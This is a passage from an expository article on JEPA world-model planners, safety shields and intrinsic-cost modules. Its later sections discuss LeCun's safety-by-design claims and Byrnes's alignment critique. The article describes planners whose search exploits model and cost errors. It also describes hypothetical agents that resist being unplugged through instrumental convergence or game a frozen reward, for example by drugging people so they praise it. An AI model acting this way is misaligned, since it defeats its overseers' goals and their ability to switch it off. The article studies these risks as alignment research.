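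Searching over noise did far better, but it added little compared with running the policy alone. Success rose from 94% to 98% on a lifting task and from 80% to 87% on fitting a part onto a peg, but fell from 83% to 79% on moving a can. As the search narrowed, it drifted toward noise values much smaller than those the policy had been trained on. Without a rule to keep the noise at its normal size, success on the can task fell to 23%.

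If a model scores enough plans wrongly, it may be better not to use it to choose plans at all. Jia and colleagues averaged the actions of the 30 demonstrations whose starting and final hand positions best matched the task. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while using a world model to choose among the same demonstrations solved at most 87. But averaging solved only 3 of 64 tasks on Wall, because the demonstrations went through the door at different times. It also solved only 13 of the Metaworld tasks without information about where the hand should end up.

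*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) also starts from learned proposals, then uses gradients to improve them within fixed limits on the actions. The method needs 1 to 32 candidates, depending on the task. All these methods rely on recordings that contain useful behavior and are less likely to find a solution that nobody demonstrated.

### Better models against stronger search

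Adversarial plans depend on prediction errors, so they might disappear as world models improve. Fine-tuning on the corrected data on Wall removed nearly all of them, which supports this view. Jia and colleagues tested the reverse on Push-T by making DINO-WM's predictor worse, reducing its numerical precision and leaving everything else the same. The cost was at fault in 22% of the failures at full precision and 91% at 4 bits.

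Searching more candidate plans helps when the model is good enough. With four times as many candidates, DINO-WM solved 70 of 96 Push-T episodes instead of 62. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43.

Lower average prediction error doesn't necessarily improve planning, because a planner has to choose between candidate plans, and an error that affects them all in the same way may do little harm. Min and colleagues split the error into a part that all candidates share and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, removing the part that differed improved the ranking of candidates more than removing the shared part did, even though it left more total error.

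*ATM* (2026) similarly reports that prediction loss is a poor guide to planning success. A network's accuracy at recovering actions from real changes in the embedding was a better guide. On TwoRoom, an adjustment to LeWorldModel cut its validation loss by about 80%, but CEM's adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

Some researchers therefore train models on the kinds of errors that planners exploit. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tests two ways to do this. One runs the planner, records what its actions do in the simulator and adds the results to the training data. This didn't improve gradient-based planning. The other makes small changes to recorded embeddings and actions, chosen to increase the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the correct outcome anyway. With this training, gradient-based planning matched or beat CEM on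 six simulated tasks in a tenth of the time. *AdaJEPA* (2026) instead updates the model after every executed action. This can correct an error before the next plan, but only after the agent has acted on it.

A simple calculation suggests that the error in the lowest predicted cost should grow slowly as the search considers more candidates, which weakens the objection that a stronger search will always find whatever errors remain. Suppose N candidates are equally good in reality, and the model's errors in predicted cost are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. On average, the lowest predicted cost will then be too low by at most about σ√(2 ln N), which is 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000. Halving σ would offset an increase from 300 candidates to about 8 billion.

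CEM samples each new round of candidates around the previous round's best-scoring plans, which include plans that the model overrates. The search can therefore move toward the model's errors. If it drew candidates at random, it would find those errors only by chance, and better models would easily outperform worse ones. The results on Wall fit this explanation, because doubling the number of rounds lowered success, while tripling the number of candidates per round didn't.

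Better models will probably make adversarial plans rare on many tasks, as they already are on PointMaze. But a stronger search needs a more accurate model, and nobody can test a model on every action sequence a search might try. Even perfect prediction would fix only one of the four forms of misspecification. For example, a planner with a perfect model but the wrong goal photograph would still put the cup on the wrong shelf.

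## Why no latent-space planner has an intrinsic-cost module

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls it a specification error when a planner's cost has no term for a hazard such as a hot stove. LeCun's intrinsic cost would supply that term for every task, without the user having to specify it. Four years after he proposed it, nobody seems to have published a JEPA planner with an intrinsic cost.

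It's hard to be certain that no latent-space planner has an intrinsic-cost module, since JEPA papers appear constantly and companies don't publish everything they build. The answer also depends on what counts as one. LeCun's module is a fixed function that scores things like damage, energy use and forbidden behavior in imagined states, whatever the task is. A trained critic predicts the module's future values. Several planners have some of these properties.

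The driving planner in *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses its route by embedding distance alone. LeCun and another researcher at AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta, wrote the paper with colleagues at New York University. AMI Labs would be a natural place for an intrinsic-cost module to appear, but it is not known whether the company has an unpublished one.

### Partial versions

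The closest match is probably the robot planner that Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) describe in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. It rolls out 16 candidate plans in a JEPA and scores each one:

J = −λ_p p_progress + λ_c p_collision + λ_s p_stuck + λ_f p_failure + λ_u u + λ_e c(a)

The p terms are predicted progress and the predicted probabilities of colliding, getting stuck and failing. The term u is the model's uncertainty, and c(a) penalizes effort, jerky movement and straying from the planned path. The weights stay the same across test conditions, so this is a standing cost for damage and effort.

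Only c(a) is a fixed formula, and it depends on the planned actions rather than the imagined state. Trained networks estimate the risks over at most the next two seconds, and no critic covers what happens later.

The fixed rules are in a separate shield, which rejects any plan that fails one of eight checks, such as joint limits, stopping distance and forbidden areas. If every plan fails, the robot stops, backs up, tries again or calls a person. The learned score can't overrule the shield. But the shield doesn't guide the search, because it makes no distinction between a plan that barely passes and one that passes easily.

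In simulation, with 600 episodes per version, the full system succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the shield alone and 3 points more often than the learned score alone, though the 3-point difference could be due to chance. Picking at random among the plans that passed the shield led to collisions in 7% of episodes, compared with 9% for the learned score alone, so the shield seems to matter at least as much as the learned score for avoiding collisions.

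The paper's main safety statistic, the share of collisions that the risk network misses, is hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues set each method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions on validation data, but report that random scores missed 88% in the test. Random scores should miss about 10% at that threshold.

A simpler version appears in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), where CEM plans in scenes with several moving balls. The planner uses an extra network head to interpret the imagined embeddings and adds a penalty for predicted collisions. This penalty is a standing cost, but it covers only one forbidden event and has no critic.

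Outside the JEPA family, SafeDreamer has the structure most similar to LeCun's. It builds on Dreamer, a world model that learns partly by reconstructing observations. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) explains that SafeDreamer adds a network that predicts the present safety cost and a critic that estimates future cost. These closely resemble LeCun's pair of modules, but SafeDreamer's agent learns to predict a cost that the environment provides at each step, whereas LeCun's agent would contain the cost function itself.

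Shmueli and Shperberg's own system, CA-MAMBA, does the same for teams of agents. It also adjusts how much the cost counts, using a price β:

β ← max(0, β + α(C − d))

Here C is the cost measured in the latest real episode, d is the allowed limit, and α sets how fast the penalty adjusts. If the team causes more harm than d allows, the penalty rises. LeCun's configurator would also reweight the cost terms, but he doesn't say by what rule.

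Latent safety filters resemble the critic more than the intrinsic cost. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which builds a safe planner on LeWorldModel, describes filters that use reachability analysis, a method from control theory for working out whether a system can still avoid failure. In its basic form, the calculation is

V(z) = min( m(z), max over a of V(F(z, a)) )

where m(z) is the present safety margin, negative in a failure. Suppose a cart is 2 m from a wall but needs 3 m to stop. Its present margin is positive, but every action leads to a collision, so V is negative. The filter has to act earlier, while V is still positive, by replacing an action that would make it negative. V therefore predicts future harm, as a critic does, but it records the worst moment instead of a sum. A filter of this kind changes an action only when safety requires it, so it has no preference between two safe plans.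 And when the margin comes from a trained failure detector, the filter also lacks the fixed function.

Curiosity is also missing from latent-space planners. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) compares JEPA planning costs with active inference, a theory in which agents value information as well as goals, and concludes that no current JEPA world model computes the value of reaching informative states.

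Some planners do use uncertainty, but they penalize it rather than seek it out. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with Manyika published in 2026, LeCun describes a form of curiosity in which an agent takes an action because it can't predict the result reliably, then corrects its model. The u term in Zhong and colleagues' score makes the robot avoid those actions. A module with both a curiosity term and the u term would need a way to decide when exploring is worth the risk.

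| Substitute | What it has in common with LeCun's module | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues' score | Standing terms for collisions, failure and effort | Fixed functions for the risks, and a critic |
| Collision term in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* | A penalty on imagined states | Terms for anything else, and a critic |
| SafeDreamer and CA-MAMBA | A present cost and a critic | A cost function that is fixed inside the agent |
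| Latent safety filters | A prediction of future failure | Any preference between safe plans, and often a fixed function |
| Uncertainty penalties | A standing term | Curiosity, which would reward uncertainty |

### What the driving scores show

AD-E2E-JEPA shows how a planner behaves when its cost has no safety term. The planner receives images from a car's front camera and the image that camera recorded four seconds later, while a person was driving. It rolls out 256 or 8,192 possible trajectories and picks the one whose final embedding is closest to that of the later image. A real car could not have this image in advance, so the setup tests the world model rather than a usable driving system.

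The benchmark, NAVSIM v2, computes its score for each scene as

score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × Q

The four multipliers are for avoiding at-fault collisions (NC), staying on drivable ground (DAC), driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). Q is a weighted average of progress, comfort, lane keeping and time to collision. A drive that leaves the road scores 0 even if its Q is 0.9, because its DAC multiplier is 0.

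Since their planner doesn't optimize for safety, Zhu and colleagues also report Q alone. These are the results on all 12,146 test scenes, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Planner | Training video | Candidates | Score | Q alone | Gap | Drivable-ground score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 10 hours | 256 | 39.8 | 66.7 | 26.9 | 67.5 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 10 hours | 256 | 63.5 | 80.1 | 16.6 | 82.4 |
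| AD-E2E-JEPA | 70 hours | 256 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 16.8 | 82.0 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 70 hours | 8,192 | 72.9 | 86.5 | 13.6 | 86.0 |

(The 70-hour versions also trained on longer rollouts.)

The gap shows that matching the right final frame isn't enough for safe driving. Most of the lost points probably come from leaving the drivable area, since the other three multipliers averaged at least 94 in the 70-hour versions. The cost compares only the final frame, so it doesn't penalize a car for cutting across a curb on the way.

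The table doesn't show that the missing safety cost explains the whole gap. Multipliers that never exceed 1 can only lower a score, so any planner that sometimes breaks a rule will have a gap. None of the four planners has a safety term, yet their gaps range from 13.6 to 26.9. Increasing the number of candidates from 256 to 8,192 closed 3.2 points of the gap with the cost unchanged, presumably because a finer set of trajectories is more likely to include one that fits the road. Better predictions and more candidates can therefore close part of the gap without a safety term.

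A driving policy can also learn to stay on the road by imitating people, without a safety term. Zhu and colleagues trained such a policy, starting from part of the same model, and its drivable-ground score was 93.7.

The direct test would be to give AD-E2E-JEPA a penalty for leaving the road and change nothing else, which Zhu and colleagues didn't do. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) has a similar feature, a gate that uses the predicted risk of leaving the drivable area, and it scored 98.3 for drivable ground on the previous version of the benchmark. But it also picks from a memory of 110,335 recorded human trajectories, so the gate may account for little of that score.

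### Why nobody has built it

Researchers' tests give them little reason to add an intrinsic cost. Researchers judged most of the JEPA planners in the earlier sections on whether they reached a goal, usually within about 100 steps. The agent in Push-T has no battery to drain or body to damage, so a cost term for either would at best leave its success rate unchanged.

Researchers who wanted to measure harm often had to create the test first. Shmueli and Shperberg added a cost for casualties to a set of StarCraft battles, and the parking benchmark described below is also new. The lack of tests probably contributed to the lack of intrinsic-cost modules, though this is an inference. It isn't a complete explanation, because Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark with built-in safety costs, already existed.

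The training data is another obstacle. Zhong and colleagues point out that recordings of successful demonstrations contain no examples of failure to learn from. They collected such examples by running a deliberately under-trained policy in a simulator, which also recorded every contact. In real recordings, they would have to infer collisions from sudden forces or from the arm failing to follow its commands.

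This explains why learned risk terms are rare, but LeCun's fixed terms wouldn't need labels. For them, the problem is more likely to be the world model, though the evidence for this is indirect. A model trained on recordings in which no arm ever touched a stove has little basis for predicting what would happen if one did, and heat may not show up on camera at all. Shmueli and Shperberg make a related point about their own world model, which may not learn to represent a cost unless it is trained to predict that cost.

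The design also has an internal conflict, because the intrinsic cost must never change but its input comes from an encoder that does. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first happens to track heat, and the intrinsic cost is that first number. An overheated robot at (3, 0) then has a cost of 3. If retraining the encoder rotates the embeddings by 90 degrees, the same overheated robot is at (0, 3) and its cost is 0.

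LeWorldModel's training does not prevent this. Its Gaussian target is equally wide in every direction, so rotating all the embeddings together leaves the loss essentially unchanged, provided the predictor rotates with them. Embedding distance still works after such a rotation, because the planner encodes the goal picture with the new encoder too, and rotating both points does not change the distance between them. This may be one reason embedding distance is so popular, although no paper seems to mention it.

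A designer could avoid the conflict by freezing the encoder, as V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM do, so that a function of its embeddings keeps its meaning. The designer could also have the model predict physical quantities, such as battery charge, alongside the embedding and define the cost on those. But the mapping between embeddings and physical quantities is learned, and if it drifts, the cost will be wrong even though its formula hasn't changed. A term like empathy has no formula, so the designer would have to train a network to compute it and then freeze that network, including any mistakes it had learned.

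The conflict therefore can't explain why even the easy terms, such as one for battery charge, are missing.

The field also hasn't agreed on what the terms should be. The systems above penalize collisions, effort, casualties and speeding, depending on the task. Even with an agreed list, a designer has to choose the weights. When CA-MAMBA's weight on casualties was five times the level at which cost and reward count equally, its agents avoided combat and never won a battle. *Towards Safe World Models* adds that a planner can keep its average cost acceptable while allowing a few severe violations, so the designer also has to decide whether to limit the average or the worst case.

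### A veto instead of a cost

The explanation with the best experimental support is that engineers who care about safety have a reason to keep it out of the cost. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, tested both approaches on simulated parking with a frozen LeWorldModel. One planner had a cost with a large penalty for plans in which a trained network predicted that the vehicle would hit something. The other used a shield:

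1. A trained network converts the imagined embeddings into the vehicle's movements, and another marks the obstacles in the current image.
2. The shield widens the predicted path by a margin of error, calibrated on 1,000 held-out trajectories to cover the true path 95% of the time.
3. It checks the whole widened path against fixed physical constraints.
4. It keeps a plan only up to the last point from which the vehicle could still stop safely.

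Each setting had 96 trials.

| Setting | Penalty: parked | Penalty: unsafe | Shield: parked | Shield: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29% | 37% | 84% | 0% |
| Tractor with trailer | 35% | 42% | 82% | 0% |
| Car, realistic images | 57% | 13% | 99% | 0% |

The two planners also predict motion differently, so the shield doesn't account for the whole difference in their results. Removing only the shield from the planner that has one gives a cleaner comparison. With the tractor and trailer, this raised unsafe trials from 0% to 34% and lowered successful parking from 82% to 60%.

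A penalty can fail when the network's prediction is wrong. Suppose a plan would overlap a parked car by 5 cm, but the network predicts a clearance of 2 cm. The penalty is zero, and the planner may well choose the plan because it is the shortest. With a 10 cm margin of error, the shield would treat the clearance as −8 cm and reject the plan. Even when the prediction is right, a large enough reduction in other cost terms can outweigh a finite penalty.

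Zero violations in 288 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%. The formal guarantee is weaker than the result because it covers errors in predicted motion but not obstacles the network fails to mark. Kim and colleagues also took their safety labels from the simulator.

A veto suits hazards with a clear boundary, such as collisions, and it needs a safe fallback, such as stopping when a car is parking. It suits energy use and wear poorly, because they get worse gradually and no plan is forbidden. The success of shields therefore explains only why planners lack the part of LeCun's module that he now calls guardrails. The drives and the costs for energy use and wear are probably missing because no benchmark requires them.

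### LeCun's case for safety by design

For years, LeCun has presented this kind of architecture as an answer to worries about AI safety. In his 2024 Harvard slides, he calls for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a summary of a talk at MIT, reports his claim that the design would make AI safe and steerable.

The argument starts from what he sees as a weakness of large language models. In *Learning Abstractions*, he says developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but there will always be a long tail of questions the training didn't cover. An agent that plans would not need to have seen a situation before. It would predict what each action leads to and choose the one with the lowest cost, and if the guardrails are part of the cost, they apply in new situations too. At Brown University in April 2026, he said that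 producing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026).

He also expects people to stay in charge of what the systems work on. He told Manyika that "we will still be their boss" even if AI systems become better than people at solving problems.

LeCun's most recent comments are more about engineering than objectives. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026) that he spoke in Seoul on October 12, 2026, and said recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed flaws in existing protections. He said better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks. Earlier that month, he blamed the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain such agents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction,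 according to the headline of Forlini's interview in *Fortune* (2026).

The argument from design is right that a planner minimizing a cost will respect a term in that cost, at least if the weight is high enough. But the planner computes that term from predicted states, which may be wrong. The penalty in the parking tests was roughly this kind of guardrail, and more than a third of the trials with the geometric car and the tractor were unsafe. The shield, also a built-in safeguard, did much better, so the experiment supports LeCun's general approach more than his proposal to write guardrails as cost terms.

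### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align agents that plan with a learned model, argued in 2023 that LeCun's design leaves the alignment problem unsolved. He accepts that such an agent would pursue low intrinsic cost, but he thinks nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic-cost module so that people would be pleased with the result.

Byrnes starts with the cost terms that are easy to write, for which LeCun suggests something like pain, hunger and curiosity. An agent with almost any strong goal has reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals, because each of these helps it reach the goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. For example, a robot that minimizes hunger has a reason to resist being unplugged. Byrnes argues that deleting the three terms wouldn't solve the problem, since curiosity may be necessary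 for learning, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives.

LeCun's design would balance these drives with social ones such as empathy, but LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In Byrnes's version, people label video frames for signs of praise, pain and so on, a network learns to predict the labels, and the designers then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

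He then describes two ways for this to go wrong:

- The frozen network could give a high score to something terrible. His example is an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they praise it constantly. A less dramatic one is an AI that edits films of happy people until some odd texture sends the score off the scale.
- The critic could misjudge plans unlike anything in its training. An agent that can invent new technology has an enormous range of plans to consider, and its search will favor any whose cost the critic badly underestimates.

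In both cases the agent's own search selects for the errors. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM already show this on a small scale, in plans that lower the predicted cost without reaching the goal. The errors there were usually in the predictor, while Byrnes is concerned with errors in the cost and the critic, but the mechanism is the same.

Freezing the module makes his first problem worse in one respect, because nobody could correct an intrinsic cost that was wrong from the start.

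Byrnes concludes that this should be settled first. He compares the paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that devotes a few sentence fragments to whether the species will care about people. He says work on the rest of such a plan should stop until someone has an answer.

### The replies

One reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's latent variables, not the raw video Byrnes had assumed. Byrnes replied that this creates a new problem, because the latent variables change as the model learns while the module has to stay fixed. This is the same conflict between a fixed cost and a changing encoder, and the reply does not resolve it.

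Another suggested that a model trained on large amounts of video could learn to predict how a person would feel in a given situation, and that this prediction could serve as the cost. Byrnes's scheme already allows for this. The designers would start from a pretrained video model and train it on labeled examples. But the model would still have to judge situations that no training video contained.

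A third asked why people don't have the same problem, since the human brain must have something like an intrinsic cost. Byrnes guesses that the brain's version would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code. If so, a good intrinsic cost is possible and not very long. But nobody knows what that code contains, and he isn't sure that radically more intelligent humans would turn out well either.

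One reader also objected that what Byrnes calls an open technical problem is really the whole alignment problem. Byrnes mostly agreed. He thinks each way of building powerful AI has its own version of the problem, and that LeCun's paper makes no progress on the version its own design faces. He does think the design helps researchers know where to intervene, because the critic and the world model are separate parts with known jobs. The reader doubted this, because values could end up in the world model, and the parts' labels might then be misleading.

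Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft, gave the most constructive reply, arguing in a separate essay that the architecture might be technically alignable in a modified form. This claim is narrower than LeCun's, since it implies that the original design isn't enough. To answer Byrnes's objection, a modified version would need a cost and a critic that stay accurate on plans far from anything in their training, or some way to keep the agent from considering such plans. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar ideas, but expects the obvious ways of doing so to severely impair the agent's ability to learn and invent.

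In 2019, before he published the design, LeCun responded to arguments of this kind by saying that they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which a machine would have only if someone built it in. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Byrnes's robot doesn't need a drive to dominate, only a preference for a charged battery over an empty one.

The dispute is about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Today's JEPA planners have no equivalent of hunger or pain, and most look only seconds ahead. Adding a low-battery term to one of them could do little more than send the robot to its charger. Byrnes's argument would start to apply if the planner could look far enough ahead to predict that someone was going to switch the robot off.
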